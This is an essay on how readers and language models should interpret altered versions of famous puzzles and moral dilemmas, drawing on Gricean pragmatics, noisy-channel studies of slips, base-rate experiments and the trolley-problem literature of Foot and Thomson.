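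In the original experiment, published in 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a description of a man drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. The description mentioned hobbies such as mathematical puzzles but was of little use as evidence. Participants relied on it heavily and gave much the same answer whether engineers made up 30% or 70% of the group. Many psychologists took this as a basic failure to use statistical information.

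Schwarz and colleagues noticed that the instructions encouraged people to rely on the description. Participants read that psychologists had written it after interviews and tests, and that a panel of experts had done very well at the same task. A participant could reasonably conclude that the experimenter wanted them to use the description.

They therefore gave 44 German students a similar description of a man called Hans K., drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Some students were told that a psychologist had written it, and others that a computer had drawn the sentences at random from the psychologists' file on him. The average estimated probability that Hans K. was an engineer was 76% with the human author and 40% with the computer, much closer to the 30% share of engineers in the group. The students gave the same sentences far less weight when they thought nobody had chosen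 them for the purpose.

The result is less clear than it sounds, because there were only 11 students in each condition and the computer version also looked different, with each sentence numbered and on a new line. The pattern also reversed when Schwarz and colleagues presented the task as a problem in statistics. The estimate was then 55% for a description by an unspecified researcher and 74% for the computer's selection, although this difference could easily be chance. Their explanation is that statisticians respect random samples, so a random selection may have seemed more representative than one researcher's summary. If that is right, a person's choice to include a detail is only one possible reason to treat it as relevant.

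Even so, this experiment bears more directly on altered dilemmas than the study of John and the cashier does. It keeps the wording the same and changes whether people have reason to doubt that somebody chose the detail on purpose, which the relevance argument assumes. People used the detail much less when they had reason to doubt this. A slip resembles the computer's selection in that nobody chose the word for its bearing on the question. A defender of substitution can therefore accept the result and say that the asker's odd word deserves no more weight than one of those random sentences. But Schwarz and colleagues told their students about the computer, whereas a model that receives an altered dilemma usually has to judge from the text alone whether anyone meant the word.

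A second experiment, with 48 American students, suggests that people also rely more on whatever the experimenter varies, presumably because the variation seems to show what the task is about. Students who judged only the man of interest gave an average estimate of 62%. Those who also judged a different man from the same group relied more on the personal descriptions, and their average estimate for the man of interest was 73%. Those who judged him twice, with a different mix of engineers and lawyers each time, gave an average of 51%.

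An altered dilemma is a variation on a famous one, but the asker usually shows only the altered version, so the reader has to remember the original. If the asker presented the famous version first and the altered one straight afterwards, the difference would be much harder to dismiss as a slip. The same model might well answer the altered version correctly then, but we would learn little from that about how it reads the altered version alone.

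### The dispute over dilution

Schwarz and colleagues' explanation is easy to extend too far, as a related dispute over the dilution effect shows. This effect is the tendency for irrelevant information to weaken people's use of relevant information. For example, evidence that a suspect threatened the victim may seem less damning when people are also told that he wears bright colours. A possible Gricean explanation is that people assume they were told about his clothes for a reason, and so try to take them into account.

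Igou and Bless tested this explanation in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) by giving people positive or negative information about a product. Adding irrelevant information made their judgments less extreme. The effect disappeared when the experimenters warned participants that some of the information might not be relevant, which cast doubt on whether the usual rules of conversation applied.

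In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data and found little support for this conclusion. A new experiment with 224 participants didn't support it either, and a meta-analysis of the available studies suggested that dilution occurs whether or not conversational norms apply. Kemmelmeier also pointed out that the effect occurs among auditors, who have to consider that the people supplying the information may be trying to deceive them. In *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), Igou defended the original findings and criticised Kemmelmeier's alternative explanation that dilution depends on people's motives.

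Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, later tried to remove the experimenter from the conversation. They asked people to act as jurors in a case based on a real trial in Paris, and analysed 185 people's answers. Some read only that the defendant had threatened the victim, while others also read that he took long strides and wore funny clothes. When witnesses supplied the information, the threat alone raised the average belief in his guilt from 59% to 66%. With the strides and clothes added, belief did not change significantly, going from 63% to 61%. Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution does not depend on conversation, since the irrelevant details came from a witness.

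The experiment makes a conversational explanation less natural, but it doesn't exclude one. Participants knew that they were reading a shortened account of the case, so they could still have wondered why someone had chosen to leave the defendant's clothes in it.

Other findings are compatible with either view. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that irrelevant details weakened people's predictions more when they expected to have to justify them. They may have been trying harder to use the details the experimenter gave them, or they may have been more cautious. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reported four studies, with 2,535 participants in all, in which irrelevant details made people's judgments of good and bad characters less extreme. It explains this without reference to conversation, arguing that a villain with a few neutral traits looks less like a typical villain.

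People let supplied details affect their judgments, even details that should make no difference. This isn't necessarily because they think somebody meant the details to count. Schwarz and colleagues' first experiment supports that explanation in one setting, but the dilution studies show that it can't be assumed elsewhere. This weakens a normative argument about cooperation less than it might seem to, because a cooperative respondent should use a relevant detail that the asker deliberately included, whatever psychological process leads most people to use it.

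### Small kiwis and dead people

Models have also made the opposite mistake of using details they should have ignored. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) created a test called GSM-NoOp by adding irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy dropped for all the models they tested, by up to 65%. These scores from 2024 are a poor guide to what current models would do, but the mistake is worth comparing with substitution even if no current model makes it.

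A solver who subtracts the kiwis has a good Gricean excuse. People who write arithmetic problems normally have a reason for mentioning the size of the fruit, so a solver who assumes that the clause has a purpose may look for a way to use it. Schwarz and colleagues defend their participants similarly, arguing that the experimenter broke conversational norms by supplying useless information in a setting that suggested it was useful, and that the resulting errors need not lead to mistakes in everyday life.

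Grice's maxim of relation only partly excuses subtracting the five small kiwis, though. It gives the solver a reason to ask what the clause is for, but size doesn't affect the count unless Oliver throws the small ones away. A cautious solver might answer 190 and add that this includes the five small kiwis.

A model goes wrong on GSM-NoOp by using an added detail that doesn't affect the answer, but goes wrong on the altered trolley problem by ignoring one that matters a great deal. A reader who expected every detail to matter might mistakenly subtract the kiwis in GSM-NoOp, but would certainly take into account that the people on the trolley track were already dead.

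It would be inconsistent to excuse the kiwi error because readers presume that supplied details are relevant, and then to excuse substitution, which ignores supplied details. Someone might instead defend both by saying that the model follows what texts of that kind usually require. School sums usually need every number, and trolley problems usually have living people on both tracks. This explains both mistakes rather well, but it treats them as habits and so gives up the claim that either answer is a cooperative reading.

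It is therefore more useful to give the same model both kinds of test. If it uses irrelevant clauses but overlooks relevant changes, a general assumption that askers include details for a reason can't explain its errors. If it subtracts the kiwis but notices that the five people are dead, the Gricean explanation for its arithmetic becomes much more plausible. A fair comparison would need alterations of similar length and prominence, since a clause about fruit is easier to notice than a single adjective.

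The defender can still cite Grice consistently in both cases by saying that a detail deserves attention to the extent that the asker probably chose it, which is roughly how the students treated the description of Hans K. Nobody types a clause about small kiwis by accident, so the solver should suppose that it has a purpose. The reader may suppose that a missing "t" in "can't" has no purpose, because that slip is common. On this view the maxim of relation applies equally to sums and riddles, and the defender must judge each altered dilemma by how likely its change is to be a slip. "Dead" is a whole word, correctly spelt and in a sensible place in the sentence, so it looks much more like the kiwi clause than the missing "t".

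## When the change may be a slip

People repair garbled speech and careless typing all the time. Psychologists of language explain how they decide when to do so with the noisy-channel account, named after Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which a message travels through a channel that may corrupt it. On this account, a reader weighs how likely someone was to mean a particular sentence against how likely an accident was to turn that sentence into the words on the page.

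"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that a candle received a daughter. But many readers conclude that the daughter got the candle, because mothers give candles to daughters far more often than daughters to candles, and a writer can easily drop the word "to".

The relevance argument applies only to details the asker meant to write. When defenders of substitution reply that the detail was probably a slip, the noisy-channel account offers a way to check how likely that is.

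### How often readers override the words

In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) gave people sentences that described absurd events but were close in wording to sensible sentences. They followed each one with a yes-no question. For the candle sentence, they asked whether the daughter received something or someone. The literal answer was no, so readers who answered yes had overridden the wording.

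The sentences differed in how many short grammatical words the writer would have had to drop or add by accident. Dropping one "to" would explain the candle sentence, and adding one "to" would explain "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". For "The ball kicked the girl", the writer would have had to drop both "was" and "by" from "The ball was kicked by the girl".

Gibson's slides for a later talk, *Language processing over a noisy channel* (2016), report how often readers kept to the literal meaning. The table shows how often they overrode it, calculated from those figures.

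| Sentences | Answers that overrode the literal meaning |
|---|---|
| Two edits from a sensible sentence | 6.6% |
| One edit from a sensible sentence | 43.9% |
| One edit, a dropped word | 54.0% |
| One edit, an added word | 33.9% |
| One edit, with errors in half of the filler sentences | 57.3% |
| One edit, with a higher share of absurd sentences | 27.4% |

Gibson and his co-authors had predicted the gap between dropped and added words. A writer can accidentally drop only a word that was already there but could accidentally add any word in the language, so any particular added word is less likely. This counts against treating "dead" as a slip, because the writer would have had to add, by accident, a word that both fit the grammar and removed the dilemma. Writing "can" for "can't" only requires leaving something out.

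Later experiments extended the list of accidents that readers allow for. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, conclude from this work that readers consider single grammatical words dropped or added, and swaps between two items of the same kind. For example, readers often mentally correct "The package fell from the floor to the table". An added adjective isn't on the list. Readers may still suspect a stray adjective, since the list only summarises the results so far, but the list doesn't support the defence.

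In German experiments with sentences like "The bone ate the dachshund", Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, found that people who answered yes-no questions rarely assumed the writer had swapped the nouns, while people asked to correct the sentences often swapped them. Bader and Meng suggest that the two tasks lead people to assign different prior probabilities to absurd sentences. Someone asked to correct a sentence already expects mistakes. People who defend answering the famous version of a dilemma tend to imagine the chatbot as a proofreader, but most people who type in a dilemma have not asked for proofreading.

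Some psychologists doubt that these answers reflect any weighing of probabilities, and attribute them to hurried reading. Either way, the rates weaken the defence. Readers overrode the text only about half the time, even when the error was a single dropped word and the literal meaning was absurd. The altered trolley problem contains nothing as absurd as giving a daughter to a candle.

### What the asker's other words show

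The last two rows of the table show that the surrounding sentences affect how readers interpret an odd one. Readers suspected more slips when the other sentences contained errors and fewer when absurd sentences were more common, presumably because they came to accept that this source produced absurd sentences on purpose. By the same reasoning, a misspelt message gives a chatbot more reason to suspect a slip, and a user who has just sent two altered puzzles has probably altered the next one on purpose too.

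Readers also learn which errors to expect. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues asked people to retype text described as transcripts of someone's speech, fixing anything the speaker had not intended. In the larger of two experiments, with 880 people, those who had seen swapped words ("in the time of nick") made more corrections by reordering words than those who had seen a mixture of errors, while those who had seen dropped words inserted words more often.

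People who had seen sentences with an extra word, however, did not reliably remove more words from the test sentences. Ryskin and colleagues had chosen a third of the original test sentences because they looked as if a word had been added, but only 12% of responses in the larger experiment removed one. So if a user keeps dropping words, the reader has some reason to restore the missing "t" in "can't" but hardly any to delete "dead".

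Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, add to the theory a quantity they call fidelity, the reader's estimate of how reliably a particular person's words match what that person means. They report that listeners repaired the candle sentence more often when the speaker had a strong foreign accent, but not for sentences that needed two edits.

One experiment they describe, by Grodner and Sedivy (2011), connects slips to Grice. When someone says "pick up the tall cup", listeners normally infer that "tall" marks a contrast with a short cup, and they look at the tall cup sooner if a short one is also in view. Grodner and Sedivy told listeners that one speaker had an impairment that causes language problems. That speaker also called objects by the wrong names and gave needlessly long descriptions. Listeners then showed no sign of making the inference. In a 2021 study by Gardner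 and colleagues, the speaker's odd behaviour was enough to produce this effect, without any mention of an impairment.

The relevance argument has the same exception for unintended words. But the listeners had reason for their doubt, while in the altered trolley problem the disputed word is the only evidence that the asker is unreliable.

### The odds that the asker meant the famous version

We can express the noisy-channel account as a formula. With only two possibilities to compare, it is simplest to use odds:

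P(famous | text) / P(altered | text) = [P(famous) / P(altered)] × [P(text | famous) / P(text | altered)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds that the asker meant the famous version, after we have seen the text. The right side multiplies the prior odds, which are the odds before we saw the text, by a ratio. That ratio is how often someone who wants the famous version would produce this text by accident, divided by how often someone who wants an altered version would produce it on purpose. "Altered" here covers everyone who means the words as they stand, including testers and people who have never heard of the famous version.

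The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 95% of people who send something like the trolley problem want the famous version and 5% want an altered one. The story can be altered in many ways, so suppose someone who wants an altered version writes this exact text 2% of the time. Suppose also that someone who wants the famous version writes "dead" by accident once in 10,000 tries.

The prior odds that the asker meant the famous version are 95 to 5, or 19. The ratio is 0.0001 divided by 0.02, or 0.005. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.095, which is a probability of about 9%. Among a million askers, 950,000 want the famous version, and 95 of them write "dead" by accident. The other 50,000 want an altered version, and 1,000 of them write this text on purpose. So 95 of the 1,095 people who send the text want the famous version.

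Now suppose the change is a single digit and this particular slip happens once in 200 tries. The accidental group grows to 4,750 people, while the deliberate group stays at 1,000. The probability that the asker meant the famous version is then about 83%, which reverses the earlier conclusion even though only the kind of edit has changed.

The result also depends heavily on the prior, as the next table shows. The middle row is the example above.

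| Askers who want the famous version | Probability it was meant, given "dead" | Probability it was meant, given one changed digit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 80% | 2% | 50% |
| 95% | 9% | 83% |
| 99% | 33% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 83% | Over 99% |

The invented 2% matters just as much as the prior, though it is easier to overlook. If people who wanted an altered version produced this text only 0.2% of the time, the figure for "dead" would rise from 9% to about 49%. If they produced it 20% of the time, perhaps because it had become a popular test, the figure for the changed digit would fall from 83% to about 32%. So an odd detail is evidence of intention only if it would be a rare slip and people would write it on purpose reasonably often.

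This answers the reader of Mollick's newsletter who asked why a model should treat "can" for "can't" differently from misspelt words. Hardly anyone misspells "surgeon" to ask a different question, so the misspelling isn't evidence for one question over another. But people do write "can" when they mean it, and a model that corrects both automatically overlooks them.

The formula also handles trick questions, which were awkward for the relevance argument. Testers count among the people who meant the altered text, whether or not they hoped the reader would miss the change, so the calculation only requires an estimate of how often they produce it.

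### Which changes look like slips

In *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), 37,370 volunteers copied text on their phones with 2.3% uncorrected errors. If we treat that as the chance of getting any one character wrong, and suppose that a wrong digit is usually one of about four others, a particular wrong digit would appear roughly once in 170 tries. The invented rate of 1 in 200 is therefore not outlandish for hurried typing on a phone. According to *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), a study of 168,000 volunteers, slower typists are especially prone to substituting wrong letters. A substitution like that can change one number into another, but it can't add a whole word to a sentence.

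People who write for language models also leave errors in. *PromptSet* (2024) collects prompts that developers had written into their programs. It estimates that about one prompt in eight contains a typo, based on a spell-checker and a manual check of 200 of the flagged errors. That figure covers typos of every kind, so it is far too high to use in the formula as the chance of one particular slip. A spell-checker would also miss "dead", "can" or a wrong digit, because none of these is a misspelling.

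These studies don't measure memory, because people who copy a text have it in front of them. Someone retelling a puzzle years later may get a name or a unit wrong without mistyping anything. In the usual river crossing, the wolf would eat the goat and the goat would eat the cabbage, so the farmer takes the goat first. Someone could easily get one name wrong and say that the wolf would eat the cabbage, and then the farmer would have to take the cabbage first.

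Writers probably notice some mistakes before they send them, though. Zhan and colleagues offer a similar explanation of why readers rarely repair "The ball kicked the girl". Balls so obviously don't kick that a writer might have caught the error, and readers may take this into account. A person who wants to discuss whether to sacrifice one life for five is thinking about living people, so they would probably notice the word "dead". A wrong digit in a puzzle about quantities is much less conspicuous.

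Studies of reading and typing suggest the following order, from the most plausible slip to the least. The order is an inference, because none of the studies counted accidental changes to famous puzzles.

| Change | What must have gone wrong | Plausibility as a slip |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, or "can" for "can't" | One or two characters | High |
| One name or unit, such as "pound" for "kilogram" | A lapse of memory or attention | Fairly high |
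| A missing requirement, such as moving the wolf and cabbage too | The writer forgot part of the task | Moderate |
| An added adjective, such as "dead" | A whole unwanted word, which the writer failed to notice | Low |
| The same change in several sentences | Several matching mistakes | Very low, unless one false memory caused them all |

The defence is therefore strongest when only one number in a puzzle has changed, as in the chameleon puzzle that researchers have given to models. Even then, whether it holds depends on how many people change that number on purpose.

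The last row of the table needs some care because repeated changes may not be independent. The altered bridge puzzle, for example, has "four" instead of "two" in two separate sentences. If these were independent slips, each with a chance of 1 in 200, both would occur once in 40,000 tries. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the probability that the asker meant the famous version would fall from 83% to about 2%. But someone who wrongly remembers a bridge for four will probably write "four" both times. If people who made the first change also made the second 50% of the time, the probability would be about 70%. So consistency is good evidence against a typing slip but much weaker evidence against a false memory. A false memory is unlikely for the bridge puzzle, though, since anyone who remembers it at all is likely to remember that the four people can't cross together.

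### Showing that a word is no accident

Speakers who know that they may be misheard can make the important words less likely to be missed. Bergen and Goodman (2014), in *The strategic use of noise in pragmatic reasoning*, built this idea into a mathematical model that combines the noisy-channel account with Gricean reasoning. In their example, someone asks "Who went to the movies?" If the answer is "BOB went to the movies", with stress on the name, listeners infer that only Bob went. Without the stress, they allow that others may have gone too.

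Bergen and Goodman explain the difference by the physical effect of stress, which makes a word louder and longer and so harder to mishear. In their model, listeners mishear 1% of the time, and stress halves that rate but takes some effort. A speaker who knows that Alice stayed at home has a strong reason to make the effort, because a listener who heard "Alice" instead of "Bob" would believe something the speaker knows to be false. A speaker who is unsure about Alice has less reason to. Listeners can work this out, so when they hear the stress they infer that the speaker knows Alice didn't go. Bergen and Goodman tested this in simulations, not on people, but their model explains how a speaker can convey something by protecting a word from error.

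Writers can use capitals or an extra word for emphasis where a speaker would raise their voice. In the altered trolley problem, "living" in "one living person" on the second track helps emphasize "dead" in "five dead people" on the first. Suppose that someone who wanted the famous version and wrote "dead" by accident would also write "living" one time in ten. This number is also invented, and is probably too high. Fewer than ten of the million askers would then write both words by accident. With the 1,000 deliberate askers unchanged, the probability that an asker meant the famous version drops from 9% to about 1%.

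The Le Chat user who described an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" made the change even harder to mistake for a slip, because "emphatically" is very unlikely to be an accident. But we shouldn't treat a lack of emphasis as a sign of a slip, since a tester who wants to know whether a model reads carefully has a good reason not to emphasize the change.

The other half of Bergen and Goodman's work helps the defence more, because they show that speakers can leave words out on purpose and rely on the listener to restore them. "Bob" alone is a good answer to the question about the movies because a listener who treats it as a damaged sentence will reconstruct the right one. In the model this works even if real errors are very rare, as long as they are possible. Someone might type a fragment of a famous riddle and trust the reader to supply the rest. That could explain the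 missing crash and the missing father in Mollick's prompt about the surgeon. It doesn't explain "can", since nobody would drop the part of a word that reverses its meaning just to save effort, and it can't explain an added word.

### Where the prior would come from

To replace the invented 95%, we would need to know what people want when they send a chatbot a near-copy of a famous puzzle. Logs of real conversations could help, because a user's second message could often reveal an intention that the first may not. For instance, the user might say that the model misread the question, or discuss the standard debate as if nothing were wrong. The share would also vary with the setting. Students revising for an ethics exam mostly want the famous trolley problem, while people trying out a newly released model may well want an altered one. When a clinician describes a real family, the prior odds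 of the famous version are close to zero, so even a high slip rate would not make that reading likely.

Language models might be able to supply the prior, since they assign probabilities to sentences. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) describes a study that did this for sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound acceptable until one tries to say what they mean. The researchers combined language models' probabilities for plausible corrections with the number of edits each correction required. The results helped explain why the illusion was stronger for some sentences than others.

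That method would be risky for famous dilemmas. A language model assigns a high probability to the standard trolley problem because the text occurs so often in its training data. The formula should instead use the share of people asking now who want the standard version, which may be much lower. If the model used a text's familiarity to estimate what the asker meant, the calculation meant to justify substituting the famous version would already be biased toward it.

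Models can still be sensitive to the kind of edit. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT, like people, overrode the literal meaning of an absurd sentence more often when a dropped "to" would explain it than when an added "to" would. But it did so for 92% of the sentences with a possible dropped word, compared with about half for Gibson's readers. That early version of ChatGPT seems to have been much more likely than people to treat an absurd sentence as a mistake.

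With the invented rates, the charitable defence is probably right about a changed digit if more than 80% of askers want the famous version. For the added word "dead" on its own, the share would have to exceed 99.5%. Better data would change both thresholds, but they would probably stay far apart, because people mistype a digit much more easily than they add a whole word by accident. The defence therefore holds for small edits where nearly everyone wants the famous version, and the relevance argument holds for conspicuous or repeated changes and wherever altered questions are common. Near the thresholds, a respondent who silently picks either reading will be wrong almost half the time.

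## Whether an easy question can be the one that was meant

According to the relevance argument, the word "dead" must matter, because a cooperative asker would not have included it otherwise. But a defender of substitution can apply the same maxim to the whole question. Nobody needs to ask whether to steer a trolley away from five corpses and into a living person. If the question was worth asking, the asker must have had a harder one in mind, and the famous version is the obvious candidate.

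This reply, which we can call the triviality objection, is better than most because it accepts Grice's account of cooperation and uses it against the relevance argument. The word "dead" seems to make the question pointless, so a reader who wants the question to have a point seems to have to ignore the word.

### How Grice treats pointless remarks

Some of Grice's own examples support the objection. In one, X has betrayed a secret to a business rival of the speaker. The speaker then says "X is a fine friend" to people who know about the betrayal. Grice reasons that unless the remark is entirely pointless, the speaker must mean something else obviously related to it, and the most obvious candidate is the opposite. So a hearer may sometimes abandon a literal reading because it would make the remark pointless.

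However, irony works only because the speaker expects the audience to notice the mismatch. An asker who writes "dead" but means "living" hasn't noticed the mismatch, and so can't expect the audience to notice it. Reading "five dead people" as "five living people" can therefore only be a correction of a mistake, not an implicature. The triviality that the objection points to is then evidence of a slip, to be weighed with the other evidence. It is strong evidence only if people rarely ask easy questions on purpose.

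Another of Grice's examples suggests a better way to deal with a pointless literal reading. "War is war" gives no information, but a hearer looks for a reason to say those words rather than concluding that the speaker got one wrong. A reader can treat the altered trolley problem the same way. If the asker is checking whether the reader pays attention, for example, the altered wording and the question both have a purpose, and the maxim of relation no longer supports two conflicting readings.

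### Questions whose answers the asker knows

"Nobody needs to ask" assumes that people ask questions to learn the answers. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished real questions, where the speaker wants to know the answer, from exam questions, where the speaker wants to know whether the hearer knows it.

Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, proposes two conditions for asking an exam question properly. The speaker must have access to the answer, and must not "officially" know whether the hearer knows it. The speaker need not know the answer, because a game-show host can read it from a sheet. The word "officially" allows for a teacher who has heard a student give the right answer in class but has to ask again in the exam to put it on record.

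If a friend asks you when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and you discover that the friend already knows, you can fairly complain, "You know the answer!" The same complaint would make no sense in an exam, where the point is to find out whether you know. The triviality objection fails against exam questions for the same reason. An exam question can even be one that almost everybody gets right. A driving examiner may ask what a red light means, and someone who has just repaired a calculator may type in 2 + 2 to check that it works.

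People also ask easy questions as jokes. In one prompt in the *Misguided Attention* collection, the farmer's cabbage is an undercover detective investigating vegetable theft, and the question is how the farmer can help gather evidence. Nobody would think the asker wanted to get a cabbage across a river, but cpldcpu reports that many models work a river crossing into their answers to such prompts.

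Exam questions can be cooperative in Grice's sense, because he rejected the idea that a conversation's only purpose is to exchange information efficiently. When the purpose is to find out what a student can do, an exam question and an honest attempt to answer it both serve that purpose. The linguist Rudin, whom Gaszczyk quotes, calls exam questions "intuitively uncooperative" in a narrow sense, because the teacher isn't trying to exchange information efficiently.

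A bigger problem is that exam questions can be hard to recognise. They usually occur in schools, quizzes and other settings that make their purpose clear, whereas a chatbot receives the same kind of text from an examiner as from anyone else. But the famous version isn't a typical real question either. Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot whether to pull the lever has a trolley coming. They may want an explanation of the debate or be curious about the chatbot's answer, and people can be curious about its answer to an easy question too.

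### Trap questions and the ways of failing a maxim

A trap question is an exam question that someone has worded so that the hearer is likely to go wrong. Whether this is cooperative depends partly on how it fails Grice's maxims, if it fails them at all. Grice lists four ways in which a speaker can fail a maxim:

- They may violate it quietly, in which case they are liable to mislead people.
- They may opt out, by making it plain that they are unwilling to cooperate. Grice's example is "I cannot say more; my lips are sealed."
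- They may face a clash, where they can fulfil one maxim only by breaking another.
- They may flout it, which means breaking it so blatantly that the hearer looks for an implicature.

A quiet violation of a maxim is the closest fit for a trap question. The tester is not opting out, because they give no sign of being unwilling to cooperate, and is not flouting a maxim, because a blatant trap would catch nobody. It is not obvious which maxim the tester violates. The altered trolley problem contains no lies, gives all the facts the reader needs, and includes a relevant word, which leaves manner. When Grice compares conversation to practical tasks, he says that he expects a partner to make clear what contribution they are making, and a tester who hides that the question is a test does not make this clear.

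A trap question seems better described as a quiet violation of manner than as a clash between maxims. The tester could claim a clash because a warning would ruin the test and so give more information than the purpose requires. But this assumes that both sides share the purpose of testing, and the hearer doesn't know there is a test. The violation is fairly minor by Grice's standards, since he thinks some maxims matter less than others, and that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says something they believe is false.

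Grice also says that if I need a spoon to make a cake, I don't expect my helper to hand me a trick one made of rubber. A tester who wrote "Here is the trolley problem" and then described five corpses would similarly be passing one thing off as another. But cpldcpu's prompt does not name the famous problem, so a reader who takes it for that problem has supplied the label themselves.

On Grice's account, a tester who hopes for a wrong answer can still be taking part in a cooperative exchange. He imagines two people mending a car together, each of whom may plan to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Their ultimate aims conflict, but they share the immediate aim of getting the car mended. A tester and a respondent similarly share the aim of getting a question answered, so the respondent still owes the tester an answer to the question as written.

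In return, the tester owes the respondent a question that they can answer from the text. cpldcpu seems to accept this, and explains that the puzzle about a man and a sheep was simplified further to leave less room to misunderstand the objective. Testers also benefit from being clear, because they learn little from a wrong answer to an ambiguous question. Grice similarly remarks that a speaker who is obscure has mainly let himself down.

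People who fall for a trap may reasonably complain that nobody warned them. In doing so, they object to how the tester treated them and concede that they gave the wrong answer.

### Easy cases in the trolley literature

The triviality objection is especially weak for trolley problems, because the philosophers who invented them asked easy questions on purpose. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working to one where there is one man. She thought we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most of us would be appalled by that, and Foot wanted to know why we judge the two cases differently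 when both exchange one life for five.

Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) begins in much the same way. Everybody she had asked said that the driver may turn the trolley, and that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy young man, against his will, to give his organs to five dying patients. Thomson uses these easy answers as data for a theory to explain. Readers who applied the triviality objection to the original case would have concluded that Foot couldn't have meant to ask about it.

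Thomson later asks a question very similar to the one about the five dead people. "Suppose there weren't anybody on the straight track", she writes, and the bystander turned the trolley anyway, killing the one workman and saving nobody. She expects the reader to agree that this would infringe the workman's right to life, and then asks how the presence of five people in danger could take that right away. A reader who responded with the usual debate about five lives against one would skip a step in her argument.

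An asker may also be wrong about which questions are easy. In another of Thomson's cases, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused side track and has guaranteed that no trolley will ever be turned onto it. One patient is having lunch there when a trolley threatens five workmen on the main track, and the mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thought it was plain that the mayor may not turn the trolley, and was surprised that some people disagreed, which she could learn only by asking them.

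### Changing one feature at a time

Foot and Thomson often test an explanation by changing one feature of a case and seeing whether the verdict changes. For example, Foot tests whether the corruption of justice explains why it is wrong for a judge to frame an innocent man. She replaces the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. We are still horrified, so the corruption of justice cannot be the whole explanation.

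The best-known form of the trolley problem is a variant of this kind. Foot's decision-maker is the driver, who will kill five people if he stays on course and one if he turns. She argued that he faces two duties not to injure people, and should do the least injury he can. The judge, by contrast, would have to injure one person to help others, and our duty not to injure people is generally stricter than our duty to help them.

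Thomson isolated the difference between killing and letting die by making the decision-maker a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets the five die but doesn't kill them. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, he may not turn the trolley, but Thomson thinks that he may. Someone who mistook her bystander for Foot's driver, and explained that it is better to kill one than to kill five, would miss the reason for her article.

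In a second variant, Thomson adds a short piece of track so that the side track loops back to the main one. The one man is now heavy enough to stop the trolley before it comes round and hits the five. The bystander therefore needs him to be there, whereas in the original case an empty side track would have saved the five just as well. The variant tests whether it matters that the rescuer uses the victim as a means of saving the others, as the surgeon uses the young man. Thomson thinks the bystander may still turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference. She concludes that using someone as a means is not what makes the surgeon's action wrong.

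Philosophers use the same method outside the trolley cases. *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), a course handout on Thomson's 1976 article, describes two men who want their wives dead. Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee. Bert sees his wife put it in her own by mistake, and he has the antidote but doesn't give it to her. Some philosophers use such a pair to argue that killing is no worse than letting die, since the cases are alike in every other respect. The comparison depends on readers noticing who poured the fluid.

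A changed detail can also remove most of the difficulty from a case, as "dead" does. Foot discusses a party of cave explorers whose fat leader gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. In one version, the leader's head is outside the cave, so he will survive if they don't use it. In the other, his head is inside and he will drown with them. Foot thinks there is no serious conflict of interests in the second version, because he dies either way and the others can save themselves. Both versions are useful to her because she compares them with different medical cases in which a doctor might consider an abortion.

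In this literature, a changed detail is normally the point of the question, but it doesn't always change the answer. Thomson considers the suggestion that track workmen accept the risk of being hit when they take the job. She asks what we would think if the six people were young children, or had been shoved out of helicopters. She expects our verdict to stay the same, which would show that accepting the risk is not what makes it permissible to turn the trolley. So in the relevance argument, we should take "meant to matter" to mean that the asker wants the reader to consider the changed detail.

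In these articles, Foot and Thomson usually tell the reader what they have changed and why. A single prompt to a chatbot gives the case without the surrounding argument, so the reader has to decide whether it belongs to this tradition at all.

### Accepting what the asker stipulates

Thought experiments also depend on readers accepting the facts they are given, including facts meant to rule out a comfortable answer. Foot observes that the explorers should obviously wait for the fat man to grow thin, "but philosophers have arranged that floodwaters should be rising within the cave."

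Scott Alexander defended this practice in a 2009 essay, *The Least Convenient Possible World*. He had asked someone whether it would be right to kill a healthy traveller and use his organs to save ten patients. The person said no, because the organs probably wouldn't be compatible. Alexander then asked what they would do in the least convenient possible world, where everyone's organs were compatible. *Least convenient possible world*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where the essay appeared, describes this as a technique for intellectual honesty. If you assume that every detail favours the idea you are arguing against, you are less likely to rely on an objection that is only a rationalisation.

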